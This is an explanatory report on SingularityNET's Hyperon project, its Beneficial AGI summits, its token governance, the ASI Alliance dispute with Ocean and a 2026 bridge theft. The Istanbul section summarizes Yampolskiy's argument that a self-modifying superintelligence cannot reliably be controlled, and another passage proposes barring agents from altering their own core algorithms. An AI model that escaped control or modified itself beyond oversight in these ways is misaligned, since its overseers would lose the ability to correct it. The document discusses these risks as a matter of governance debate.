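Hyperon has no results of its own yet, so the case for it depends on the argument that language models, the leading approach, will fall short. In 2023 Goertzel and colleagues argued that these models generalize only slightly beyond their training data, and seem broad because that data covers most of what people care about. They expected the models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, such as those in scientific research or groundbreaking mathematics, and to produce derivative creative work. Alexey Potapov, one of MeTTa's main developers, thought a language model might work as something like a reflex or a skill within a larger mind, directed by explicit knowledge and reasoning.

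Michael Duncan of Rejuve Biotech applied the argument to biology. Scientists publish far more about some human genes than about others, so a model trained on their papers inherits the imbalance and "recycles" old assumptions. It also invents facts and has no direct contact with laboratory equipment or raw data. Potapov acknowledged that Hyperon has difficulties of its own. Its graph would have to grow to hold at least as much as a language model takes in, and Hyperon would have to avoid the brittleness often found in AI built on hand-written rules.

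The specific predictions have not held up well. ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, though with a test setup adapted to the company's models. Goertzel's own use of language models also counts against the predictions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro did most of the work on his 30-page honesty paper, with help from Claude and Gemini, and he estimated that this was 20 to 50 times faster than writing it by hand. Language models also helped him design the tests for Hyperon. Yet his *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network* still describes 2026 as a "post-LLM, post-scaling AGI moment."

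Goertzel's narrower claim, that language models should be combined with other parts, has held up better. The makers of the leading systems have added tools, memory and ways for many agents to work together. But Goertzel thought the most important addition would be a shared graph of explicit knowledge, with logic running over it, and the large laboratories have made most of their progress without one.

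OmegaClaw would be a good place to test whether the graph helps, because its language model can also run without the graph. Goertzel wants to move control step by step from the language model to AtomSpace. He says the agent so far has only a "thin but real" layer of Hyperon and still lacks Hyperon's more sophisticated control of reasoning, its methods for inventing new concepts, and the planned links between AtomSpace and the language model's inner workings.

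## The Beneficial AGI summits

Hyperon's developers have not decided which values it should have or how to test for them. SingularityNET has put such questions to invited guests at two conferences, both called the Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference (at an unconference, the participants choose the topics). The first took place in Panama City from 27 February to 1 March 2024, and the second in Istanbul from 21 to 23 October 2025. Goertzel announced the series in October 2023 and published "A Beneficial AGI Manifesto" a month later.

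Goertzel already ran a yearly research conference on how to build AGI. Wood and Angelica explained in *From AGI to BGI* (2024) that the summits were meant to cover which designs would be good for people and other sentient beings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, held an unrelated conference called Beneficial AGI in 2019.

### Who paid and who came

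SingularityNET organized the Panama summit with TrueAGI, another company that Goertzel heads, according to The Millennium Project's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference* (2023). The Millennium Project, a think tank for futures research, was a sponsor, and two of its leading members, Jerome Glenn and José Cordeiro, sat on the organizing committee and spoke. Other sponsors paid for social events, according to the agenda of the 2024 Beneficial AGI Summit. TrueAGI hosted a private dinner for advisers, SophiaVerse a reception and HyperCycle the closing party. The chief executives of SophiaVerse and HyperCycle each appeared on stage twice. The SingularityNET Foundation hosted the Istanbul summit. The organizers do not seem to have published a budget for either summit.

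The organizers of the Beneficial AGI Summit counted 1,149 registrations for Panama, including 175 people who came in person, from 22 countries. The rest signed up for a free online stream, so the total is a poor measure of how many people watched. The event page for Istanbul, SingularityNET's *Beneficial AGI Summit & Unconference 2025*, lists 228 attendees but does not specify whether that includes online viewers. The organizers reviewed applications to attend in person and gave priority to people in relevant industries, academia and the media, although the Beneficial AGI Summit website promised an event "accessible to everyone."

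Of the 52 speakers on the Panama agenda, 11 are listed with a position at SingularityNET, and at least six more had close ties to it, such as its co-founder David Hanson and Anton Kolonin, who designed its reputation system. Together they made up about a third of the speakers. The outsiders included the economist Robin Hanson, the novelist David Brin and the AI researcher Joscha Bach. Neither the Panama agenda nor the published speaker lists for Istanbul include anyone from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Meta, so the summits gave SingularityNET's circle little chance to argue with the companies it most distrusts.

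Most of the coverage comes from people with ties to the organizers. Mindplex, the magazine that published the fullest accounts, is affiliated with SingularityNET. David Wood, who wrote two of them, was SingularityNET's foresight adviser in 2024 and spoke at both summits. Goertzel wrote the foreword to a book by Glenn, who wrote a short trip report on Istanbul. Because of these ties, their praise is weak evidence, but their complaints are more credible, and Wood made several.

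### Panama: what "beneficial" might mean

In his opening talk, Goertzel borrowed the term "d/acc" from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The "acc" stands for accelerating progress, and Goertzel took the "d" to mean both "defend" and "decentralize." Wood and Angelica reported that both ideas were popular but that there was "wide uncertainty about what they implied." Defense and decentralization can conflict, since a decentralized AI is harder to switch off.

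Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, raised a problem that decentralization does not solve. Courts, markets and other institutions that help people coordinate currently depend on human minds. If AI does this work better, it is rational to hand over more and more of it. Human autonomy may then become unnecessary or inefficient, even if the AI is well aligned. Sandberg called this the "second order alignment problem." In this scenario, SingularityNET could keep its promises of no single owner and no malevolent AI, and people would still gradually lose their say. This might begin in a market where programs hire other programs, among other places.

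Mihaela Ulieru, SingularityNET's "Chief AI Alchemist," warned of a "Moloch" race, in which competitors each give up something they value because they fear losing to the others. She thought better incentives were the answer. Her talk's title asked whether decentralization would save the day. That is a fair question, since a marketplace with thousands of sellers has more competitors who might cut corners than an industry with four.

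The speakers also wanted different things from AGI. Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, presented a nine-square grid that sorted people by what they want (to preserve humanity, to let it progress, or "ascension") and how they hope to get there (by controlled, collaborative or open means). People in opposite corners can all say they favor Beneficial AGI. A reviewer of the later Istanbul summit, for instance, wrote that giving birth to superintelligent "mind children" was a cosmic duty, which would alarm someone who mainly wants humanity to survive. Another Panama panel debated whether utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics was a good starting point for AGI and reached no firm conclusion.

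### Istanbul: can anyone control a superintelligence?

The most formal debate in Istanbul was over how cautious to be. Goertzel and the philosopher Max More defended a "proactionary" approach, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Wood and the biotechnologist Gregory Stock defended the precautionary approach, which puts it on the developers. Mindplex's *Beneficial AGI Summit 2025* (2025), a review by someone who watched online and sided with Goertzel and More, reports Goertzel's remark that neither opponent was really a "doomer." Stock's talk supports this, since he argued that AI would not destroy people because the two would depend on each other, and that the real danger was control by humans.

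Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who had also sat on the Panama panel about risks, disagreed with the organizers much more deeply. He gave his talk by Zoom on the second day because airlines had cancelled two of his flights to Istanbul. According to Wood's *Five of the Best* (Mindplex, 2025), the call took half an hour to connect, and Yampolskiy asked why anyone who had just watched that would expect to control a superintelligence.

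His serious argument began with the claim that the largest AI models are already too complex for people to explain fully. A less intelligent observer cannot reliably predict what a more intelligent agent will do, and people may be unable to check a proof that such an agent is safe. The agent can also change itself, so a test of one version may not apply to the next. Finally, control has to work every time, and no software has ever met that standard. In September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy compared the hope of controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine."

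To illustrate the last step with invented numbers, if a superintelligence has a 1% chance of failing catastrophically each year, it has a 37% chance of getting through a century without disaster. At 0.1% a year the chance is 90%, but it keeps falling in later centuries. The argument has a gap, because the annual risk need not stay constant. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total risk never exceeds 2%. An optimist has to explain why the annual risk would keep shrinking while the system grows more powerful.

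Neither Mindplex account records a reply from Goertzel to Yampolskiy. The summit was running so far behind schedule that there was no time for questions, and the next panel handled the subject badly. One panelist suggested giving AI the goal of serving humanity. Wood objected that nobody knows how to program such a goal into today's dominant kinds of AI. Another panelist asked why companies did not build critical thinking into their systems, though they were already working hard to do so.

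Three weeks earlier, Goertzel had answered a related argument in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*. The essay returned to his old objection to Yudkowsky's side, that real minds do not simply optimize, and urged people to build mutually beneficial relationships with AGIs as they grow. This does not answer Yampolskiy, whose argument applies to any complex system, whatever its motives. A kind AGI can still make a terrible mistake, and someone can still hack it. Goertzel might reply that he hopes for a good relationship rather than control, but people would then have no remedy if the relationship went wrong.

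Wood also wanted to ask Yampolskiy about controlling developers before they create an AGI, which Wood considered an easier problem. Yampolskiy had pointed out that laws against computer viruses have not stopped people from writing them. Wood would have replied that governments never tried very hard, since their security agencies found some of the same software flaws useful for surveillance. The virus example also raises a problem for the permanent ban on superintelligence that Yampolskiy later demanded on the podcast, because such a ban would have to restrain people who ignore the law.

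Glenn sided with Wood on this question. He described years of meetings with United Nations officials, which had led a council of former presidents of the General Assembly to accept a report on governing AGI in May 2025. He wrote in *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) that people at the summit tended to expect AGI to concentrate power more than anything in history, unless decentralized approaches and international coordination succeed. He and Goertzel both fear this concentration of power, but Goertzel has long doubted that governments could run an AGI project. Cordeiro was less worried about power and presented a scenario in which a robot becomes prime minister of Japan and AI helps to prevent a nuclear war.

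In his closing remarks Goertzel said AGI might be 2 to 15 years away, a much looser forecast than his deadline of 2028.

### Working groups, drafts and grants

The Panama summit produced more discussion than finished work. Small groups met for about two hours on the first afternoon, each starting from three prepared questions, and later presented their findings on stage. Goertzel introduced a working document called "BGI: Principles & Practices" (BGI stands for Beneficial General Intelligence). Anneloes Smitsman, head of EARTHwise Ventures, presented a draft constitution for AGI. Its signatories promise "common good governance" to support long-term collective wellbeing.

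Baruo (2024), in *Advancing AI Governance*, summarizes a post in which SingularityNET regretted the lack of synthesis between the participants' ideas on consciousness, democratic decision-making and AGI design. The company planned to form a "BGI Collective" by fall 2024 to continue the work and help organize the next summit. The websites for the 2025 summit credit SingularityNET and unnamed partners, but do not mention the Collective.

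The second summit was also delayed. In March 2025 the Lifeboat Foundation (2025), a group concerned with threats to human survival, was still advertising it for 26 to 28 May. Its unconference lasted half a day, compared with two full days in Panama. An app for proposing sessions mixed up the time zones, so the organizers stuck a sheet of paper on the wall near reception. One participant called the result "very poor." Wood concluded that decentralization is hard, and that saying "AI" and "blockchain" does not make people collaborate. The failure was minor, but a few hundred sympathetic people in one hotel are much easier to coordinate than the public.

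A more lasting project is BGI Nexus, which Goertzel promoted in Istanbul. According to its survey on AI ethics, BGI Nexus is a not-for-profit initiative under the SingularityNET Foundation. It uses the survey to ask people who should shape AI's direction, but says only that their answers "may inform" research and policy. BGI Nexus also offers grants for beneficial AI projects.

One BGI Nexus grant vote had 25 eligible proposals. Each voter saw eight pairs and chose the better proposal in each, judging by impact, innovation, and ethics and safety. This sensibly spared voters from reading every proposal, but 25 proposals make 300 possible pairs, so each voter judged less than 3% of them, and the ranking would be unreliable if few people voted. Voters also made only one overall choice per pair, so they could prefer an exciting project to a safer one.

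None of the accounts links either summit to a change in the marketplace's contracts or rules, or in Hyperon's code. At the Istanbul summit, Goertzel promoted ASI:Chain, a project that was already under way.

SingularityNET does not seem to have held or announced a Beneficial AGI summit in 2026. Its July event in San Francisco, described in SingularityNET's *AGI-26 Conference*, was part of the older research series. The alliance continued some of the arguments in an online series, *The Ten Reckonings of AGI*. In one episode, reported in IT Brief UK's *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control* (2026), the technologist Jaron Lanier told Goertzel that "society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI." That demand is hard to meet in a network designed to have nobody in charge. Goertzel has also used the BGI name for a new venture, OpenBGI, which is recruiting senior managers,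 unconventional researchers and investors to deploy the first human-level AGI.

### How a conference could change an AGI's values

A conference can influence technology if someone with power acts on its conclusions. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to discuss the risks of combining DNA from different species. Their meeting mattered because the US National Institutes of Health, which funded research, turned their conclusions into specific rules the following year. Laboratories that wanted the agency's money had to follow the rules, and it could punish those that broke them.

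The Beneficial AGI summits have no such step. Smitsman's constitution may be admirable, but an engineer cannot test whether a program satisfies "common good governance." A usable rule would be narrower. It might, for example, bar any Hyperon agent from changing its own core algorithms until an outside team has run a fixed set of tests and published the results. The developers could build this rule into the software, and others could check whether they had.

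SingularityNET chooses which services appear on the marketplace website, and its foundation awards grants, so it could require every applicant to pass safety tests agreed on at a summit. This would give the summit's conclusions some force, though it would not bind a developer who copied Hyperon's open code and removed the rule.

Participants could also persuade the engineers directly. Alexey Potapov of the MeTTa team shared a panel with Bach and Goertzel in Panama, where a good objection might have changed his mind about a design. This is probably the most realistic way for the summits to influence Hyperon, but it would leave an AGI's values to the judgment of a few developers, however many people had registered for the stream. A month before the Panama summit, Wood warned in the article *For Beneficial General Intelligence, good intentions aren't enough!* (2024) that the most urgent dangers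 come from the systems that precede Beneficial AGI. Most of those systems belong to companies that were not on the agenda.

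## Who controls the network: foundation, token holders and key holders

Under the early plans, the network's token holders would take over, in stages, the SingularityNET Foundation's power over the marketplace and the grants.

### The plan to hand over power

SingularityNET's 2019 whitepaper set out a timetable for voting by token holders, with each AGIX token counting as one vote. Holders would vote on minor changes in the first two years and on major changes in the third and fourth, with 51% needed to pass either. From the fifth year, a major change would need 65%. This summary comes from SingularityNET's *Decentralization Blueprint*, whose four main authors were two members of the elected Supervisory Council, a member of its task force and an employee of the foundation.

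The foundation roughly kept to this timetable. It put large strategic decisions to AGIX holders and required 65%, and in April 2024 the holders voted on the biggest decision in the project's history, a merger. But the timetable covered only the vote, and the foundation kept control of everything before it. Only the foundation could start a vote, and it chose the type of voting, which wallets qualified, and the date on which it would count their tokens. Holders could accept or reject a finished proposal but could not amend it or put forward their own. "Community input is different from community rights," the council wrote. In many countries, a company's shareholders have more power, because a large enough group can call a meeting and propose a resolution.

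The foundation also kept control of the project's money. The whitepaper promised that the community would eventually manage the project's wallets, but in 2024 the council still listed this as a goal. The foundation wrote the project's mission too, and the community had no procedure for ratifying or changing it.

Deep Funding, the grants program, is the main exception. Community members vote on which developers get money to build AI tools for the marketplace or to work on more general AI. The votes cover only grants, so voters could pay a team to write safety tests for Hyperon but could not make Hyperon's developers run them. The council thought it "fairly easy" to let a community spend discretionary funds, but found that community involvement was "not always welcome" in major strategy. It also noticed that many grant winners seemed to lose interest in SingularityNET after being funded.

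At their first meeting, the council's members realized that they had no idea why people had voted for them. Their term lasted seven months, their recommendations were not binding, and there was no procedure for handing their work to anyone else when they finished.

They were particularly worried about safety. They wrote that SingularityNET was putting more and more money into development and "almost nothing towards ethics and safety," and that it made ethical decisions behind closed doors. They suggested that a good test of whether this had changed would be at least one case in which an independent body stopped a foundation project on ethical or safety grounds, though no such body existed in 2024.

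### How a few holders can decide a vote

Even with better procedures, token-weighted voting favors the rich. It is hard to say how much it favored them at SingularityNET. Anyone can look up how many tokens an address holds, but not who owns the address, and searches in December 2026 found neither turnout figures for the AGIX votes nor a breakdown of who held the tokens.

A hypothetical example shows why both would matter. A project with 100 million tokens votes on a merger, which needs 65% of the tokens cast. All the largest holders vote, along with half of the medium-sized holders and one in ten small holders.

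| Holders | Accounts | Tokens each | Accounts that vote | Tokens cast | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 5 | 6 million | 5 | 30 million | 61% |
| Medium | 100 | 300,000 | 50 | 15 million | 31% |
| Small | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 4 million | 8% |

The merger needs 31.85 million tokens voted in favor to pass. The five largest holders have 30 million, so with seven medium-sized holders they can outvote the other 1,043 accounts. The five can also block the merger by voting no, even if everyone else supports it.

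Much of this power comes from low turnout. If every holder voted, the five would have 30% of the vote, which is not enough to pass or block a proposal.

Whoever writes the voting rules may have more influence over the result than any voter. Suppose the foundation in this example excludes the five largest accounts because they belong to exchanges, which hold tokens for thousands of customers. That rule would be defensible, but it would give the medium-sized holders 79% of the vote, and 42 of them could pass the merger by themselves.

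The 65% threshold limits the foundation by making its own proposals harder to pass. But it doesn't help holders who want a change the foundation opposes, because that change never reaches a vote. The council wanted to let people outside the foundation submit proposals and to give a say to groups other than token holders, for instance through a citizens' assembly. SingularityNET's volunteer Ambassador Program had gone further and made it a principle to keep governance separate from tradable tokens.

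### A merger by yes or no

In March 2024 SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol announced the merger that created the ASI Alliance. BlockEden.xyz (2026) puts its value at $7.5 billion and says token holders had approved it by April with "overwhelming support." Lawyers at Mayer Brown (2024) thought it might be the largest decentralized joint venture ever proposed. The alliance's governing council consisted of founders: Humayun Sheikh of Fetch.ai as chairman, Goertzel as chief executive, and Bruce Pon and Trent McConaghy of Ocean.

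The merger was less decentralized than it might appear from the vote. According to the SingularityNET council, the foundation negotiated the deal in private, announced it and then called the vote. The partners also drafted the alliance's constitution in private and planned to release it once the result was known, so a yes vote approved a constitution that the voters had not read.

The Supervisory Council publicly disagreed with the foundation about the merger because it feared a concentration of power. It noticed that the foundation's employees did not contradict their employer during the campaign, which is normal in a company but awkward in a project meant to be something other than a company. The council's members also wondered whether their dissent would hurt their chances of getting another position in the project.

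The partners fixed the conversion rates at 0.433350 FET for each AGIX and 0.433226 FET for each OCEAN. Conversion began in July 2024 and was voluntary. The partners renamed the shared token ASI but did not write a new contract for it, so most exchanges still list it as FET.

The merger changed both the token and who could vote. Ocean's token holders would have held about 23% of the planned supply of 2.63 billion FET if they had exchanged all of their roughly 1.4 billion tokens. Some members of SingularityNET's community worried that the newcomers would have different aims. The alliance also added a council above the voters. According to the Blueprint, the council would have two representatives from each founding organization and would decide when to release tokens. Major decisions, such as admitting a new member, would need both the council's approval and a vote by token holders.

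### Ocean leaves

On 9 October 2025 Ocean withdrew its directors and resigned from the alliance with immediate effect. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reported that Ocean wanted independent funding and its own token, and planned to use some of its profits to buy back and destroy OCEAN. By then holders had exchanged about 81% of all OCEAN for FET, leaving roughly 270 million OCEAN at 37,334 addresses. The alliance said publicly that "transitions are natural."

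In *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the ASI Alliance's directors accused Ocean of an apparent breach of contract and said they would suspend the bridge through which people exchanged OCEAN for FET. The owners of those 37,334 addresses were not involved in the dispute. They had been offered a fixed exchange rate, but a handful of directors could switch off the software that provided it.

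The larger dispute was over about 700 million OCEAN that Ocean had set aside for its community. In May 2023 Ocean had created 719.1 million tokens, 51% of the supply, in a "multisig," a wallet that needs signatures from several people before it can send tokens. Ocean then gave up ownership of the token's contract, and with it any special powers over the code. The arrangement was very decentralized by the usual standards of cryptocurrency, even though the few people who held the wallet's keys still controlled half of the tokens.

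CryptoSlate's *Crypto's flagship AI project fractures* describes a lawsuit by Fetch.ai and other plaintiffs against Ocean. They allege that Ocean had told the public that OceanDAO, an organization meant to run itself by rules and smart contracts, would distribute the community's tokens as rewards. By their account, OceanDAO's assets instead went to a new Cayman Islands entity, Ocean Expeditions, in late June 2025. Ocean Expeditions exchanged about 661 million OCEAN for 286 million FET at the start of July, then sold roughly 263 million FET, more than a tenth of all the FET in circulation. Ocean left the alliance in October. The plaintiffs say the sales lowered FET's price and robbed the community of its rewards.

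Ocean calls the accusations "false, misleading, and libelous." According to *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens* (Okoth, 2025), Ocean says that Ocean Expeditions is an independent trust that holds the money for the community's benefit. It argues that neither OceanDAO nor Ocean Expeditions signed the merger agreement, so neither owed the alliance anything. It says Fetch.ai broke the agreement by failing to put 110.9 million FET into the exchange bridge. Converting all the remaining OCEAN would take about 117 million FET. The alliance's directors acknowledged that about 110 million FET had not gone into the bridge, and were taking legal advice on whether the community could vote to destroy those tokens.

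The two sides agree on much of what happened. Ocean has acknowledged the July exchange and that Pon is the sole director of Ocean Expeditions. They disagree about how much money was raised. Unchained reported that the blockchain-analysis firm Bubblemaps had traced nearly 270 million FET, worth $120 million, to the trading platform Binance or to a private dealer. Ocean puts the money raised at $22.4 million. The transfers do not prove that anyone sold the tokens at the market price, but nobody has publicly explained the large gap between the two figures.

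In *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, the ASI Alliance asked the best question: if these tokens belonged to the community, when did the community vote to exchange and sell them? It also asked who had chosen the key holders and how anyone could remove them. Ocean's argument about who signed the merger agreement may succeed in court, but it does not answer these questions. The alliance had good reason to ask them, though it could have done so before the merger. In October 2025 Sheikh, the alliance's chairman, offered a $250,000 reward to anyone who could identify the signers for OceanDAO's wallet, so he apparently did not know who controlled half of a partner's tokens.

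The questions are also uncomfortable for SingularityNET. Its token holders had approved a merger without seeing the constitution, and its foundation still controlled wallets that the whitepaper had promised to the community. Nobody has accused the foundation of selling the community's tokens for its own benefit. But SingularityNET's token holders, like Ocean's, depended on the good behavior of whoever had the keys.

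For a few days in October a settlement seemed possible. Cointelegraph posted on 24 October that Ocean would return about $120 million in FET (Bubblemaps, 2025). Evidently no settlement was reached, and on 4 November the company Fetch Compute and three token holders filed a class action in federal court in Manhattan against Ocean's foundation, Ocean Expeditions, OceanDAO and Ocean's founders, alleging fraud and breach of contract, among other things. Sheikh had earlier promised to pay for such a case himself (Okoth, *Ocean Protocol’s Sudden Exit from ASI Alliance Triggers Legal Action*, 2025). Ocean's lawyer, Preston Byrne, dismissed it as "a very strange lawsuit" aimed at social media. SingularityNET is not among the plaintiffs that CryptoSlate names. Goertzel said he had been "very unpleasantly surprised" by some of Ocean's actions but would leave the legal side to the lawyers.

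In February 2026 the founders asked Judge Dale E. Ho to dismiss the case, arguing that a New York court has no jurisdiction over defendants in Romania and Germany, or over OceanDAO, a decentralized organization. Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al* lists this as the latest step, and searches in December 2026 found no ruling. If a decentralized organization has no home jurisdiction, people who think it has wronged them may have nowhere to sue it.

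### The theft of September 2026

The dispute with Ocean was about what the rightful key holders did. In September 2026 somebody else got hold of the keys.

SingularityNET's bridge lets people move tokens between Ethereum and other blockchains. A user gives up tokens on one blockchain, and a server run by the project signs a message confirming this. The user presents the signature to a contract on the other blockchain, which creates the same number of tokens there. The contract cannot read data from the first blockchain and checks only that the signature came from the right key, so anyone who can produce valid signatures can create tokens without giving up any.

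Over the weekend of 19 and 20 September, an attacker did this on a huge scale. *$2M stolen in triple attack on Fetch.ai, NuNet, and SingularityNET* (Toon, 2026) relies mainly on a report by Bitquery, a blockchain data company. The attacker took FET from Fetch.ai's bridge and created new tokens of NuNet, a computing project that grew out of SingularityNET. Hours later, they used SingularityNET's bridge to create AGIX and the tokens of two other projects, World Mobile Chain and Cogito. The security firm PeckShield had already posted an alert with much lower figures.

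| Token | Bitquery's count | PeckShield's alert |
|---|---|---|
| FET (Fetch.ai) | 8.7 million taken | not given |
| NTX (NuNet) | 400 million created | not given |
| AGIX (SingularityNET) | 900 million created | 260 million created |
| WMTx (World Mobile Chain) | 500 million created | 53.8 million created |
| CGV (Cogito) | 500 million created | not given |

Toon does not explain why the two counts differ. PeckShield's alert covers only Ethereum and went out on 20 September, shortly after the attack began. Bitquery's larger totals probably include tokens the attacker created on other blockchains, after the alert, or both. PeckShield's count is lower for both WMTx and AGIX, so a simple mistake about one token is less likely to explain the difference.

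The attacker made about $2.25 million, far less than these numbers suggest. The stolen FET sold for about $1.2 million, and the four newly created tokens brought in about $420,000, including $30 from the half billion CGV. The rest came from some wallets and a payroll contract. PeckShield valued the attacker's holdings at $16.77 million, including $14.42 million in AGIX, but the attacker could not realistically have sold them for that much. A week earlier, only about $122,000 of AGIX was being traded a day, so the AGIX alone was worth almost four months of normal trading. Other holders probably lost more than the attacker gained, because the prices of the four tokens collapsed.

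The theft would also have corrupted any vote, because the whitepaper gives each token one vote. The 900 million new AGIX would have carried almost as many votes as the billion tokens SingularityNET originally issued. The foundation could have excluded the attacker's wallets or counted everyone's tokens as of an earlier date, but the holders would then have depended on the foundation's judgment to protect their vote.

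Rekt, a website that covers cryptocurrency thefts, reported that the attacker had got into SingularityNET's cloud infrastructure and that valid signatures had authorized the new AGIX, WMTx and CGV. The contracts may therefore have worked as designed. The attacker also emptied 16 wallets, at least four of which Bitquery had earlier labeled as belonging to SingularityNET or NuNet staff, and took $289,575 from a payroll contract. These projects have separate names, tokens and communities, but one attacker reached them all within days.

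An earlier audit did not prevent any of this. Hacken's *Smart Contract Code Review and Security Analysis Report for SingularityDAO* (2024) examined a bridge contract called TokenConversionManagerV2. Neither Toon nor Rekt's summary names the contract the attacker used, so Hacken may have reviewed a different version. Even if it was the same one, the audit would have helped little. Hacken did not review the contract that creates the tokens, and warned that it could not guarantee the security of the signatures because a server produced them off-chain. It also noted that the developers' tests did not cover transfers between two blockchains.

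According to Hacken, the bridge's owner could replace the key that authorizes transfers, change the limits on each transaction and change the maximum number of tokens that the bridge could create. The token had no maximum supply. One person or a small group could therefore set every limit that might have slowed a thief. Anyone could read this in the published code, but the public had no say over who held the keys.

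Rekt found that the biggest cryptocurrency losses in the first half of 2026 had also come through "the keys, signers, and people around the code" in projects that had passed their audits. A better design would require, for example, five of nine independent organizations to approve each large transfer, so an attacker would have to break into five of them. This would be slower and more expensive, but it would decentralize the network more than publishing another repository would.

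Searches in December 2026 found no public statement by the SingularityNET Foundation about the theft, so it is unclear what the foundation has changed. Toon reported on 21 September, citing Bitquery, that most of the signing keys were still the same.

### Do young projects need stewards?

The foundation's defenders can argue that a young project needs someone to look after it. The whitepaper's timetable reflected this view by giving token holders the major decisions only after two years. The Supervisory Council, though critical of the foundation, accepted that decentralization can conflict with "financial viability or speed of execution."

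The theft supports this view in one respect. The attacker moved from one bridge to the next within hours, faster than any community can debate and vote. The token contract in Hacken's report includes a role that can pause it in an emergency, but someone has to hold that role and be available to use it.

The foundation may also be preferable to the token holders because it at least has a stated mission to develop Beneficial AGI. A large holder may have bought the tokens last week and may want only a higher price. As in the hypothetical merger vote, a dozen such accounts could decide a major question if most holders didn't vote. Handing the network to token holders would remove the foundation as its steward without giving the public more control.

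These arguments support giving stewards emergency powers and finding something better than token-weighted voting, but they do not justify letting only the foundation call a vote, or asking people to approve a constitution before they could read it. The merger was not an emergency, so the partners could have published the constitution first, with a delay of a few weeks. Holders could also have suggested changes to the deal without slowing anyone's response to a theft.

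A steward's power should also have an end date and some outside check. The whitepaper gave dates for the votes, but the Blueprint lists no date by which the foundation must give up its control over proposals. The council felt "a deep urgency" to decentralize the network's core systems before AGI emerges. If Goertzel is right that AGI will emerge by 2029, the foundation has about three years left, and the network's stewards may still hold the keys when it does.

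## What has been delivered, and how critics judge it

SingularityNET has built a working marketplace, released an early version of Hyperon and helped set up ASI:Cloud. It is hard to find out how many people use them, because the company does not seem to publish how often customers call its services, how many of them pay or how much the sellers earn. Outside critics have therefore had to judge the project mainly by its design and its publicity.

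### Who uses the marketplace

SingularityNET probably has at least some of the figures. According to its product description on SoftwareOne, a site that sells business software, the platform tracks successful calls. A high total would not necessarily mean many paying users, because most services offer some free calls. A thousand curious visitors could make several thousand calls without paying.

In an interview that seems to date from 2023, The Cryptonomist told Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer, that the marketplace "seems not so busy." Adams replied that it had the potential to make AI more democratic, but gave no usage figures. She did say that transfers across the bridge between Ethereum and Cardano, another blockchain, had grown by 68% in number and 50% in volume from 2022 to 2023. But people move tokens between blockchains for many reasons, most of them unrelated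 to buying AI.

Token trading is no better as a measure of demand for SingularityNET's services. The daily AGIX volume that Johansen reported includes speculators' same-day trades. Marketplace customers now pay mostly in FET, which customers also use to buy Fetch.ai's products, so FET's price and trading volume don't show that demand either.

| Measure | Published figure | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
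| Services listed | No official total found, though anyone can read the Registry | Supply, including services that nobody uses |
| Calls | None found | Use, including free trials |
| Paying customers | None found | Demand |
| Sellers' revenue | None found | Demand, if the customers are genuine |
| AGIX traded in a day | $121,830 (September 2026) | Interest in the token |
| Bridge transfers | Up 68% from 2022 to 2023 | Movement of tokens between blockchains |

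An outsider could estimate the revenue from the escrow contract. Ethereum records the amount whenever a seller collects money from a payment channel, so adding up these amounts would give a rough sales total. The total would omit authorizations that sellers had not yet cashed, and it could include payments sellers made to themselves to look busy. It would still be far better than anything now available, but nobody seems to have published it.

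*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), an analysis for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, lists SingularityNET among the main projects but gives no revenue for it. It reports that Bittensor, a comparable network on which people earn tokens by running AI models, had revenue of $43 million in the first quarter of 2026. Another such network, Akash, rents out computing power and earned about $1 million from leases in the first quarter of 2025.

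Wu's other figures show why activity should not be mistaken for demand. Chutes, the leading part of Bittensor, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in token rewards as it earns from customers. Another network, io.net, lists 327,000 registered computing devices, but only 2,000 to 7,000 of them, at most about 2%, are active on a typical day. The list includes fake devices from an attack in 2024. Wu complains that the data needed to assess this industry "barely exist," so SingularityNET's silence is not unusual, but it is awkward for a project that offers transparency as an advantage over large companies.

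### Pizza and insurance

SingularityNET's best-known prospective customer was Domino's Pizza in Malaysia and Singapore, which had more than 260 stores and 4,000 staff. Enterprise Times' *SingularityNET to partner with Domino's Pizza for AI with blockchain* (2019) reports that SingularityNET promised feasibility studies, workshops, and algorithms to improve the business, and that supply and delivery were the most pressing problems. Goertzel spoke of "projects we are discussing" and a "future partnership," which suggests that they had not yet agreed on anything specific.

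Some coverage made the plan sound more advanced than a feasibility study. Supply Chain Dive wrote that Domino's seemed to be one of the first companies, if not the first, to test blockchain-based AI. A feasibility study comes before a test and may show that there is nothing worth testing.

The deal does not seem to have produced any published result. *Technology keeps Domino's at the top of the pizza game* (Tan, 2020), published eight months later, describes the same Malaysian and Singaporean business's new app, live tracking of delivery riders and an AI marketing system that was "still learning." One executive also looked forward to software that would use recent sales to calculate how much cheese managers should order, which is the sort of supply problem that SingularityNET was meant to work on. The article does not mention SingularityNET. This is weak evidence, since a feature article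 can easily leave out a supplier, and SingularityNET could have supplied the marketing system. But the business would have had an obvious reason to publicize a successful first use of AI from a blockchain marketplace.

The agreement with PICC, the People's Insurance Company of China, was looser still. PICC's financial technology arm signed a memorandum to open a start-up accelerator in Beijing. Finextra's *Singularity Studio and PICC FS forge AI and blockchain pact* lists marketing, voice recognition, claims handling and fraud detection as the first areas of work. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Blockchain AI Platform Singularity Signs Agreement with People's Insurance Company of China*, PICC's partner was Singularity Studio, a for-profit spin-off, rather than the foundation behind the marketplace. Even a profitable product for PICC might therefore have brought the marketplace no customers.

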